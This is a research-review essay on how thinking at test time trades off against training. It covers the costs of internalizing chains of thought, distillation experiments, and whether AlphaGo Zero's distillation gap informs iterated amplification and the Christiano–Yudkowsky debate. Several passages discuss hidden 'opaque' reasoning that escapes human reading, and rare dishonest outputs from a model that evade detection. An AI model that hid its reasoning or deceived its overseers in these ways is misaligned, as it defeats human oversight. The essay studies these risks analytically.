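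Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the overall cost of a given task falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At a factor of ten, a task that takes $50,000 of computing today would take $500 in two years. Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by a factor of more than 10 between April 2023 and March 2025. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of reaching fixed scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The median fall was a factor of 73 a year, but weighting the trends by their precision gave 32,000, and leaving out one threshold, which the very expensive o1 had distorted, gave 27.

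The cost of the hardest tasks that models can do may still rise. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled human would need to complete it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to divide the cost of a task by that human time. OpenAI's o3 cost about $40 per hour of human work at its most efficient, but about $350 on the longest tasks it could complete with a 50% success rate, compared with $120 for a human engineer. For xAI's Grok 4, the cost rose from $0.40 to $13. Ord warns that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models, so their real costs may have been several times lower.

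Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model can cost more to run because it is thinking more about the same task or because it is doing a bigger task, which would also cost more if a person did it. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a large rise in cost relative to human labour, though it illustrates this with invented data. Ord already divides by human time, so bigger tasks alone would not raise his figures.

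Ord and Epoch AI mostly describe different quantities. The first model to complete a very hard task may need an enormous amount of thinking, while last year's hardest task becomes cheap. Ord's chart plots each model at its release, so it can't show how the cost of a fixed task falls afterwards.

But a falling price doesn't show that training has replaced thinking. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to economic forces, more efficient hardware and better algorithms. A company can lower the price by cutting its profit margin or buying faster chips, without reducing the number of operations. Better software for running a model also lowers the price without any change in training, and a better training method can lower it without more training compute. An exchange rate between training and thinking should include only savings that come from more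 training compute.

Some of the decline probably comes from amortization. Developers distil the reasoning of large models into small ones, and they train small models on far more text than would make the best use of the training compute. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42 per cent a year relative to the best size for their training compute. Both practices use more compute in training to save some on every later answer. Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so benchmarks may exaggerate how well this works.

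The FrontierMath token counts are more informative than the prices, since chips and profit margins don't affect them. But GPT-5.2 may be a larger model that does more computing per token, and OpenAI has not published how much training compute either model used. Some of the 38 million tokens saved may also have been unnecessary repetition. Anthropic shortened its model's reasoning considerably between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, and a model can learn to leave out wasted text without learning to solve more of the problem in each forward pass.

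## Can a long chain of reasoning be trained into a single forward pass?

Researchers use the word "distillation" both for training that keeps a language model's chain of thought and for training that removes it.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models, which had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It had trained the smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which contained reasoning written by R1, and they learned to write long chains of reasoning too. Most use less compute per token than R1, but they still need thousands of tokens for a hard problem. This is like keeping a chess program's search but giving it a smaller network.

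Other researchers train a model to answer without writing the chain. Only this removes test-time compute in the way that searchless play does.

### What counts as internalization

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a definition that covers both chains of thought and tree search. It starts from a network with weights θ and a slow procedure P that calls this network, usually many times, to produce an answer. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if

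h(θ′, x) = P(h(θ))(x) for every input x

and the network with the new weights takes less time than the procedure. Here h(θ′, x) is the output of a single call. For a chain of thought, P runs the network T times, adds each new token to the input and keeps only the last token. A network that has internalized the chain produces that last token in one pass.

The procedure may call the network but may not change its weights, so training doesn't count as a slow procedure. The old and new networks must also be of the same kind, which excludes copying a large model into a small one.

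Few real systems could meet a condition that covers every input, so Tsilivis and colleagues add a weaker version. It requires only that the network and the procedure have nearly the same average error on inputs of a particular kind, which is possible even if they make different mistakes.

AlphaGo Zero is an example. Its loss function trains each network to match the move probabilities that search produces on self-play positions. The finished network was still rated 2,130 Elo points lower without search than with it, so a single forward pass remained far from replacing the search.

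### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer does many computations in parallel but only a few in sequence. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with limited precision, one forward pass can be reproduced by circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a set number of their inputs are 1. The depth of these circuits stays the same however long the input is, and their size grows only as a power of the input length.

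The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, which includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers. Most computer scientists believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that an ordinary program solves quickly by working step by step, such as tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements. Nobody has proved this, so the limit on a single pass is a well-supported conjecture for these problems.

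A chain of thought removes the limit, because each token goes back into the network and the next pass can build on it. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of tokens it writes can grow as a power of the input length. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, has 12 layers, so writing 246 tokens before its answer lets it apply nearly 3,000 layers in sequence.

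Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this count into a safety measure, following a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind. The measure is the longest series of computing steps that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. Training a chain into a single pass doesn't lengthen that series, but feeding unreadable vectors back into the network in place of tokens does. Redwood Research wants AI companies to disclose how much of this hidden reasoning their designs allow.

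Chess and Go look even less suitable for a fixed number of layers. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess on an n×n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under a version of the Japanese rules. Both proofs use positions on a large board where finding the winning move also solves a problem already known to take exponential time. The chess proof leaves out the fifty-move rule because the games it constructs can be enormously long.

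A fixed-depth transformer therefore can't play perfectly on boards of every size, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The same is true of a tree search or a chain of thought whose length grows only polynomially with board size, so the theorems don't explain why a network is weaker than its own search.

An 8×8 chessboard has a finite number of positions, so a large enough table or network could hold the best move for each. Theorems about boards of unlimited size don't establish what is possible on a fixed board, including how large a network must be to play very well. Ladders and deep mates are more informative about real networks than these theorems are.

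### Hard problems with easy typical cases

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang argued that the success of Go networks should make people less confident about which problems are out of reach, and he wondered whether the usual understanding of computational hardness is incomplete. He also pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, in which a fairly small network replaces an enormous physical simulation. He suggested that if so much computation can fit into one forward pass, simulating the weather may also take far less computation than people assume. He added that none of this is a mathematical proof, and that a strong Go network has not solved Go.

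The host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued more modestly that such problems are hard in the worst case, but the cases people care about usually have a lot of structure. He contrasted them with a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one character changes the whole output. A good hash function has no coarse property, like who is ahead in Go, for a network to estimate. Jang agreed but pointed out that cryptographers have not proved that fast approximations to hash functions don't exist.

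In this form the argument is sound, but it shows only that a single forward pass can give approximate answers to typical cases. Jang also said that the raw network eventually does all the work of the large computer that ran AlphaGo's search, and that further search then improves on the network. In AlphaGo Zero, that improvement was very large.

A long computation can sometimes fit into a few layers even when the answer has to be exact, not just a coarse property. In arithmetic every digit has to be right, but some long calculations can be rearranged so that most of their steps happen at the same time.

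### Adding a list of numbers

Suppose a network has to add 3, 6, 5, 5, 2, 4, 6 and 1 modulo 7, so that only the remainder after division by 7 matters. It can keep a running total, or add neighbouring numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
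| In parallel | 2, 3, 6, 0 | 5, 6 | 4 | | | | |

Both methods need seven additions, but the parallel one finishes in three rounds. Doubling the list doubles the number of sequential steps and adds only one parallel round. A list of T numbers therefore takes about T steps in sequence and about log₂ T in parallel.

The shortcut for addition also works for any semiautomaton, a machine with a finite number of states that moves to a new state with each input. Each input represents a map from old states to new ones, and neighbouring maps combine in pairs just as the numbers do.

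Tsilivis and colleagues used tasks of this kind to find out which method a network learns. They trained transformers to write out every intermediate state, then removed these states from the training examples one at a time, from the left, until only the answer remained. The main experiments used four-layer networks and inputs of 15, 20 or 25 steps. They ran each setting 30 times and counted a run as a success if the network answered more than 95 per cent of new examples correctly.

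Networks trained only on final answers failed, while those that wrote out the steps succeeded. Gradually removing these steps often produced networks that gave the right answer with no intermediate tokens, sometimes with only one layer. There were far more possible inputs than training examples, so the networks can't have memorized the answers.

Among networks with about the same number of parameters, wide ones internalized the 25-step task more often than deep ones, and 25-layer networks did poorly. This suggests that the network did not move the running total into its layers, with one layer for each step, because deeper networks should then have done better.

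This may be because a transformer can add all the numbers in a single layer and then only has to convert the total into a remainder. With 25 numbers from 0 to 6, the total lies between 0 and 150, and over that range the remainder rises from 0 to 6 and drops back to 0 more than 20 times. Representing that many rises and falls takes many units in the same layer, which would explain why width helps.

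It would also explain the main weakness of these networks. Tsilivis and colleagues tested them on lists drawn to shift the total, and accuracy on these lists fell as more of the chain was removed. In training, each number came up equally often. About 95 per cent of totals for 25 such numbers lie between 55 and 95, so a network is hardly ever trained on a total of 30 or 130. A network that writes out its steps only has to handle sums up to 12, all of which occur constantly in training. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect something similar, that computing the remainder for many numbers at once is hard to learn reliably from random lists. By their own strict definition, these networks have not internalized the procedure.

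Networks succeeded less often at internalizing remainders modulo 11 and 13 than modulo 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues connect this with the fact that 11 and 13 are prime. A network can find a remainder modulo 15 by combining the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5, and they prove that the network width this requires grows with the sum of such factors. That sum is 8 for 15 and 11 for 11. But 16 is a power of a single prime and can't be split this way, so by this measure it should have been the hardest of the five. The proof concerns how compactly a network can represent the answer, and the link to how easily it learns the answer remains a conjecture.

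### Learning a task by way of its steps

Training may never find a solution that a network can represent in one layer. The standard example is parity, in which the network receives d bits and has to tell whether the number of ones in a hidden group of k of them is odd.

If 12 of 25 bits matter, there are about 5.2 million possible groups of 12. A network that computes the parity of 11 of the correct 12 bits is still right only half the time, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is close. This is why parity is so hard to learn from final answers alone.

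The written steps provide the missing guidance. The first step is the first relevant bit, the second is the parity of the first two, and so on. Each step depends on the previous one and one new bit, so the network can find the relevant bits one at a time. When training then removes the steps from the left, the network only has to add one more bit at each stage to a parity it already computes directly.

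Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified one-layer transformer. The training time grows only polynomially with the number of bits, and the final network gives the right parity for every input in one pass. However, the simplification makes the task much easier, because a built-in function turns even totals into 0 and odd totals into 1, and the network has to learn only which bits to add. In the experiments where networks failed on unfamiliar lists, they had to learn this conversion too, and Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to that.

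An experiment with a two-layer network supports the general idea. Each input had 25 bits, 12 of them relevant, and one label in ten was deliberately wrong. The network failed to learn the task from final answers alone, but succeeded when it was also given the intermediate parities and these were gradually withdrawn. Written steps can therefore be necessary for learning a task even when the finished network doesn't need them to answer, much as some networks in MuZero's tasks needed search during training but little of it during play.

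Training also worked without the gradual schedule, when examples with chains of every length were mixed from the start and each example indicated how long the answer should be. A user can then ask the same network for a direct answer or for the full chain. The network did better on unfamiliar inputs when it used the full chain. A network whose training had gradually removed the chain could no longer use it.

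### Multiplication without the working

The method of removing tokens one by one comes from experiments on language models. In an earlier attempt, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), Deng, Prasad and colleagues trained a teacher model to write out its steps and then trained a student to reproduce the teacher's internal states. They hoped the reasoning would run "vertically" through the layers instead of "horizontally" along the text.

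*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) used a simpler schedule that gradually removes the written working during training. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 before the answer 408, with all digits in reverse order so that it can start with the units. Training then deletes the first token of the working, later the first two, and so on until the model writes the answer directly after the problem.

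Each deletion disturbs training, so the researchers made two adjustments that kept it stable. They reset the optimizer, the program that sets the size of each weight change, whenever they removed another token. They also deleted a few extra tokens in about 2 per cent of cases, which prepared the model for the next stage.

These results are for GPT-2 Small. The working is the chain of thought the model writes, and the last column compares the final model's speed with that of the model that writes the working.

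| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | With working (%) | Trained on answers only (%) | 2023 method (%) | Gradual removal (%) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100 | 29 | 97 | 100 | 6 times |
| 5 | 74 | 100 | 1 | 10 | 95 | 7 times |
| 7 | 148 | 100 | 0 | – | 95 | 8 times |
| 9 | 246 | 100 | 0 | – | 99 | 11 times |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model stopped writing out 246 tokens of intermediate steps and lost one percentage point of accuracy. This is the clearest case of a long chain of reasoning trained into a network. It doesn't conflict with the limits on what a fixed-depth network can compute, because multiplication is in TC⁰.

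The model writes the answer one digit at a time, with a forward pass for each digit, and can use the digits it has already written, so strictly speaking it doesn't produce the answer in a single pass. The test problems had the same number of digits as the training problems, so the results don't show whether the model can solve problems with more or fewer digits.

With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer learn to do all of the working without writing it out. When it wrote out part of the chain, it still solved more than 70 per cent of the problems, and it ran four times as fast as it did with the full chain.

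Removing the chain of reasoning takes a lot of training. For multiplying seven-digit numbers, the schedule removed 8 tokens in each pass through 808,000 problems, and removing 16 at a time gave worse results. Deleting all 148 tokens therefore took about 19 passes, or 15 million examples. By the rule of thumb that training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, the compute saved matches the compute spent on this training after roughly 30 million multiplications. This estimate assumes that half of the chain was present on average, and it leaves out the initial training with the full chain, which the model needs whether or not the chain is later removed.

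Deng and colleagues also tried the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had reduced the solutions to short equations, and the typical chain was only about 24 tokens long.

| Model | With chain (%) | Trained on answers only (%) | Gradual removal (%) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41 | 13 | 30 | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44 | 17 | 35 | 67% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 74 | 28 | 31 | 7% |
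| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 68 | 38 | 51 | 43% |

A chain of 24 tokens in word problems was harder to remove than one of 246 in multiplication, so length is a poor predictor of difficulty. Every nine-digit multiplication follows the same procedure, but each word problem needs its own sequence of operations, which the model has to work out from the text. Model size doesn't predict success either, since Phi-3 gained only three points from the method.

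Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta found a similar divide in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They had a language model answer questions using various slow procedures, kept the results that agreed across repeated attempts, and trained the model to give the final result immediately. This worked when the slow procedure was to rephrase the question first, to remove misleading material from it, or to judge answers by several criteria separately and combine the verdicts. It failed for chain of thought on GSM8K. The procedures that could be replaced mostly change how a model reads its input or combine judgements that don't depend on each other, whereas each step in a chain of arithmetic needs the result of the previous one.

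### Shorter reasoning in current models

Modern reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of thinking before a separate, readable solution. If training removes only the thinking, the model can still reason while writing the solution.

Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, used Qwen3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which can answer with or without thinking. They made two copies of the same model. The teacher receives the question together with all or part of a thinking trace, and the student receives only the question. The student writes a response, and training reduces the sum over its tokens of

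KL( student's probabilities given the question ‖ teacher's probabilities given the question and the trace )

where both copies also receive the response so far. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student thus learns to continue as if it had already done the hidden part of the thinking. The researchers varied how much of the trace they hid, from none to all of it.

One student model trained on GSM8K and another on graph colouring, the task of colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The table gives approximate results for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

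| Version | GSM8K solved (%) | Tokens | Colouring solved (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without thinking | 86 | 260 | 29 | 1,500 |
| Original, with thinking | 94 | 2,300 | 92 | 6,000 |
| Trained with 30–70% of the trace hidden | – | – | 96–97 | 3,000–4,000 |
| Trained with the whole trace hidden | 92 | 290 | 12 | 70 |

On the word problems, the fully trained student recovered most of the benefit of thinking with an eighth of the tokens. But it still wrote about 290 tokens, slightly more than the original model without thinking and roughly ten times the length of the chains that Deng and colleagues removed. That leaves plenty of room to write out the arithmetic, so the student may have learned to write better short solutions rather than to calculate more in each pass.

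The answer to a graph colouring problem is just a list of points and colours, so a student that skips the thinking writes almost no reasoning. It used 70 tokens and solved fewer problems than the original model did without thinking, because the original still wrote about 1,500 tokens. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the model can't fully internalize this task and needs some intermediate tokens. That fits the theory, since no efficient general method for graph colouring is known, but a different training method might still work.

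Even the shorter traces in the third row are weak evidence of internalization. On the word problems, a student trained with none of the trace hidden wrote about as few tokens as one trained with 70 per cent hidden. The first student had nothing to internalize, so some of the shortening must have another cause. Kalwar and colleagues suggest that this form of training makes a student settle on one of the teacher's typical styles of response, which may happen to be short.

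The results for unfamiliar problems are more encouraging than those of Tsilivis and colleagues. Students kept their advantage on harder problems from the same field, and training on one field did little harm to their performance in the other. Students that learned to copy shortened traces did worse on unfamiliar problems. The successful students still wrote out some of their reasoning, so they could work through a new problem in steps.

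*HYPERTHINK* (Kim, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the thinking trace with a temporary change to the model. A second, smaller network reads the question and adjusts a few of the main model's parameters, about 90,000 out of 600 million in one case. The adjusted model then writes a short solution without a thinking trace. The second network is trained to make these solutions match the ones the model writes after thinking. Kim and colleagues report that the method helps most when the answer has to come almost as fast as it would without thinking, particularly in mathematics and general question answering.

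Unlike ordinary internalization, this approach gives each question its own weights. But reading the question and choosing the adjustments adds only a fixed number of layers, so the limits on fixed-depth computation still apply to everything before the first written token. Any longer sequence of steps has to happen as the model writes the solution.

A related method replaces the first few written steps with vectors that only the network can use. In *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026), a small added network produces four blocks of four vectors, and the main model processes each block before the next one is made. The main model's weights don't change, and it writes the rest of its reasoning as text. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.8 to 79.3 per cent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and the time per problem fell by 19 per cent. For a Qwen model of the same size, accuracy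 rose from 77.6 to 79.7 per cent. Because the blocks are processed in sequence, part of the saving comes from more compact steps rather than from doing everything in one pass.

Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) note in *LoRi* that models trained to reason without a written chain still tend to be less accurate than models that write out their reasoning. Their method trains a student to match the overall pattern of the teacher's internal states, and it comes close to the accuracy of written reasoning on mathematical problems.

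### What models can do without writing anything

Most of these experiments train a model for one kind of task, but ordinary training also gives general-purpose models some ability to answer directly. When Deng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for immediate answers, it solved 44 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 91 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. For four-digit multiplication the figures were 4 and 77 per cent.

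In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had newer models answer fairly easy mathematics problems immediately. He rated each problem by how long a typical AIME participant would need to solve it. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, solved half of the problems that would take such a person about three and a half minutes. Greenblatt estimated that the length of problem models could solve at this rate had been doubling about every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more informative than the number of minutes.

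He also found that recent models do better if the prompt repeats the problem several times. The repetition adds no information and no layers, but it gives the network more token positions where it can compute in parallel. This is another sign that models work in parallel when they answer directly, and it fits the addition experiments, where width helped more than depth.

Each new model does more in a single forward pass than the last, which counts as amortization. But written reasoning improved over the same period, so this gain doesn't show that a model's direct answers are catching up with its written reasoning.

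Written reasoning has a further advantage when a question combines facts that training never brought together. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) taught Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts and then asked it about their consequences. For instance, it should conclude that dogs are warm-blooded from "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". Models often fail at this when they learned the two facts separately, but succeed easily when both are in the prompt.

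The researchers compared two remedies. The first generates consequences from the facts and adds them to the training data. The second uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recall relevant facts in a chain of thought before it answers. To test how well each remedy transfers, they also taught the model a separate set of facts without applying either remedy to them.

On that separate set, the prepared consequences gave no measurable improvement over ordinary training, while models that wrote out their thinking did about as well as on the first set. Preparation also takes much more compute as knowledge grows, because any pair of facts might imply something new, and a thousand facts form about half a million pairs. A chain of thought has to combine only the facts that a question needs.

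Thinking helped more with some kinds of questions than others. A model that has learned only to match a fictional celebrity's name to a description struggles to give the name from the description. There is no intermediate fact to recall, so the model has to propose names and check each against what it remembers. Doing this raised accuracy well above chance, but the models often made mistakes when checking and were still far less accurate than models that had all the facts in the prompt.

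## How far does the evidence carry over to amplified human deliberation?

Iterated amplification aims to produce a model that is both safe and competitive, meaning that it performs about as well, at a similar running cost, as the best model a developer could train without regard to safety. If safe models were much weaker or more expensive, the developers who worry least about safety would have the advantage.

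*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into two parts. A method is competitive in training if a team with a reasonable lead can use it without losing that lead. It is competitive in performance if the finished system can do the work that people want advanced AI to do. The gap between a network alone and the same network with search mainly affects competitiveness in performance.

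A distilled model can be weaker than its amplified teacher and still be competitive, because competitiveness is judged against rival models. How much the gap between model and teacher matters depends on what the model and its rivals each do at test time.

| Rival system | Safe system | Disadvantage from the distillation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | Answers at once | None, if both models have a similar gap |
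| Searches or thinks at length | Thinks at length in a safe way | None directly, since two slow procedures compete |
| Searches or thinks at length | Answers at once | The whole gap |

In Go, the situation in the last row would be hopeless, because AlphaGo Zero's raw network would almost never beat the same network with search. Today's reasoning models already think at length, so the claim depends on whether the safe system can too.

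That is uncertain because a search favors options that its value estimates rate highly, even when those estimates are wrong. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano writes that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned, that is, trying to do what its users want. According to *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, he also acknowledged that ALBA, one of his versions of the scheme, could align systems that work by learning but not those that rely on search, logic or other kinds of thinking that are hard to learn.

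The safe system could instead run its own amplification step at test time. A human would be too slow to take part in every answer, but copies of the model could take the human's place, as Hubinger notes they can already do for part of the training. The system might still be too slow. In an exchange published by MIRI, Christiano wrote that even a tenfold slowdown would leave such a scheme "almost totally doomed". If rivals answered immediately, a safe system that needed thousands of calls per answer could not compete.

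### Christiano's case for the comparison

Christiano's argument starts from the problem that reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's policy instead learns from a procedure that improves it. If researchers found a procedure that made a policy more capable while keeping it aligned, a similar training loop could produce a powerful and aligned system. Christiano suggests that letting a policy think for longer might be such a procedure, if the policy starts out close enough to aligned.

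Suppose someone has a model that imitates a competent personal assistant. She asks one copy to find a time for a meeting, another to order lunch and a third to balance a budget, and then combines their work. She then trains a new model to produce the team's decisions directly. Each copy does only what a human assistant would do, so there is some hope that the whole team stays aligned.

With a perfect learner, this process would approach what Christiano calls HCH, an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Hubinger points out that reaching this limit would take infinite data, model size and training time. Even then, the tree could solve hard problems only if people could always divide a task they can't do into easier ones. A problem that requires sudden insight might not divide this way.

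Two details in Christiano's description don't fit AlphaGo Zero. He describes the policy and value outputs as if they were trained before the search, but AlphaGo Zero searches in every training game from the start. That order fits the original AlphaGo better, but the original did not train its policy on its own search, so it had no moving target. He also includes a rollout in the amplification step, although AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts.

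The first mistake doesn't affect his argument, because he goes on to describe the right loop. The second obscures the fact that the information about who won comes from finished games, not from the search. The loop is therefore not a pure example of a policy that improves by thinking longer.

### Yudkowsky's objections

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky bases his main objection on this difference in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the exchange in which Christiano made his remark about slowdowns. He argues that people understand how MCTS works and why its results can improve the next search. A precise definition of winning also keeps the program aimed at the right goal, while a group of model copies dividing up a question has no such definition.

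Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary recurrent network whose Go moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Engineers train a second network to jump to the state that the first one reaches after 100 rounds. They then run the first network from that state for another 200 rounds, train on the result, and repeat the process. If the first network stops improving, the later rounds add nothing, and the engineers have no outside measure of whether the play is getting better or worse.

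Amplification can therefore reach only what the original system could reach by thinking indefinitely. Christiano accepts this limit, but he expects people to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each person has only a short time. Neither of them offers evidence on this point. The Hex results don't settle it either, because human deliberation may have no equivalent of searching the entire game tree.

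Yudkowsky also doubts that short pieces of work can add up to deep understanding. As he understands the plan, each simulated person works for only a day, because month-long tasks would produce too few training examples. He asks how a series of workers who can barely learn algebra in a day could invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspects they could do it only by following the steps of a program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then not influence what the program did.

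Christiano replies that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so the task is to build weak agents without those pressures and combine them without adding any. He doesn't assume that aligned parts always form an aligned whole. He thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far people can divide intellectual work, and he proposes to test this on simple tasks where their predictions differ.

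The distillation gap matters most for Yudkowsky's objection to imperfect copies. He agrees that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original. But imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. For example, a Go program that beat the historical master Shusaku would be easier to build than one whose play a scholar could not tell from his.

Real copies will therefore contain errors, and the kind of error matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent. He would not trust a copy merely because human judges could not tell it apart from Christiano, since it might differ in dangerous ways they could not detect.

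Christiano agrees that perfect imitation is implausible. He hopes to rely on a more capable overseer that can inspect a model's reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations where a model would behave worst. He considers both problems hard. The goal is a copy that is no less safe than its teacher, though it may be much less capable.

AlphaGo Zero's raw network is weaker than its search, but this seems harmless because both seem to play for the same goal. That is only weak evidence about other systems, because AlphaGo Zero was trained only to win at Go.

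### Can a safe copy compete?

In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a reader named Ofer argues that making distillation safe is the hardest part of the plan. Ofer thinks ordinary supervised learning is not safe enough, so developers might have to use only models that they can verify or understand. Ofer doubts that models trained under such restrictions would keep up with unrestricted ones.

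To make his view precise, he supposes that OpenAI could build artificial general intelligence in X years if it ignored safety. He then estimates the probability that it could build an aligned version through iterated amplification within various multiples of X years.

| Time allowed | Ofer's probability of success |
|---|---|
| X | 0.1% |
| 1.1X | 3% |
| 2X | 5% |
| 5X | 10% |
| 10X | 30% |
| 100X | 60% |

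Ofer therefore gives a 70 per cent chance that the safe version would take more than ten times as long or never succeed. His estimate covers only a narrow form of the scheme, in which distillation consists of supervised learning and whatever is needed to make it safe. He says he knows of no strong evidence either way.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who often writes about AI alignment, holds a similar view. He thinks a developer who cares only about efficiency will probably achieve more of it than one who also needs safety. But he wonders whether he should defer to Christiano, who has more detailed reasons for optimism. Christiano wrote in 2017 that there might be as much as a 50 per cent chance of eventually using the basic strategy to train safe, state-of-the-art agents of one common type. He later described the available approaches to safe distillation as very difficult, but saw no convincing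 reason to rule them out.

Christiano hoped that early research would reveal whether the problem was too hard for a technical solution. Wei Dai doubts that such research would give a clear answer. Little progress on a safety method could mean that the goal is impossible, or that the researchers chose the wrong approach or started too early. He fears that optimists would stay optimistic until it was too late to prepare a political response.

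The measurements from games can't settle this dispute, because the researchers trained their networks without safety restrictions. If such restrictions make copying less accurate, a safe distilled model should fall further short of its teacher's performance than an unrestricted one would on the same task.

### Repairing the damage in the next round

AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, suggests a less demanding standard than exact imitation. He first separates capability from alignment in Go. An aligned but weak program tries to win and fails. A capable but misaligned program is good at steering games towards some other result, and one could be built by combining MCTS with a value network that rates positions arbitrarily.

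AlphaGo Zero can behave a little like the misaligned program when its value output overrates a bad position, because the search then steers toward that position. But evaluating the positions that follow can reveal and correct the mistake. According to Mennen, search therefore increases both capability and alignment. Training the policy to imitate the search reduces both, because the copy is imperfect. The loop works as long as each round of search gains more than the copying loses.

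By this standard, distillation may do some damage as long as the next amplification step repairs it. AlphaGo Zero also trains its value output on the actual winner of each game, an advantage that Mennen's account leaves out. But the loop can repair only mistakes that occur in its games. KataGo, for example, kept misjudging surrounded rings of stones because they were rare in its self-play.

In iterated amplification, the human overseer has to do much of the correcting. If nobody on the team recognizes a mistake, the overseer can't correct it, and the next model may learn it from the team's answers.

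### What Go provides that open-ended questions lack

A Go program has an exact simulator, since the rules determine which position follows each move. It can produce as many training games as its developers have the compute for. A system that advises on economic policy has to predict the consequences of its advice, so its training targets will contain the errors of those predictions. Those targets will also be scarcer if people have to help produce them. The lack of a simulator mainly makes distillation harder.

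Every finished game of Go also has a known winner, even if both players moved at random. One reader of Christiano's post argued that this keeps the policy grounded. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Another reader objected that amplification is grounded too, because a human eventually has to answer without the model's help. A commenter agreed that this is true when training data is collected, but pointed out that copies of a model consulting one another receive no signal like the result of a game. Without a known winner, distillation is harder because the value output has no independent target, and mistakes are harder to notice.

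Developers can test whether search improves a Go network by having it play with and without search, and they can play a new network against the old one. To test amplified deliberation similarly, someone would have to judge whether the team's answer was better than the model's own, which may be impossible if the question is beyond the judge's ability. Without such a test, it is harder to notice that the teacher has become worse or that the copy has lost something important, although the teacher's answers are no harder to copy.

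Open-ended questions also vary much more than Go positions. Go has an enormous number of positions, but they all use the same board, pieces and rules, so a pattern learned in one game often applies in another. A model that answers open-ended questions may meet kinds of question that never came up in training. This variety makes distillation harder and its failures harder to notice, since a test can cover only a small part of the possible questions.

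Yudkowsky's calculation in his exchange with Christiano shows how hard it can be to notice a rare failure. Suppose that a dishonest model gives an altered message a probability of one in a million and otherwise predicts human messages accurately. It would take about a million comparisons with a real human to shift the odds against the model by a factor of 2.7, and about seven million to shift them by a factor of 1,000. If each comparison required a day of human thought, seven million would take about 19,000 years. Christiano thinks that, under plausible assumptions, a better method would need only a small, fixed number of comparisons per bad model, but he doesn't spell out the method.

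Finally, an Elo rating summarizes a Go player's strength in one number, so developers can see how much the network loses without search. An assistant's answers can be accurate, honest, useful or safe to different degrees, and an average score could hide a serious loss in one of these qualities. The lack of a single measure mainly makes failures harder to notice. Developers can still train a model to predict its teacher's words, but a model that matches most of them may still have lost one of these qualities.

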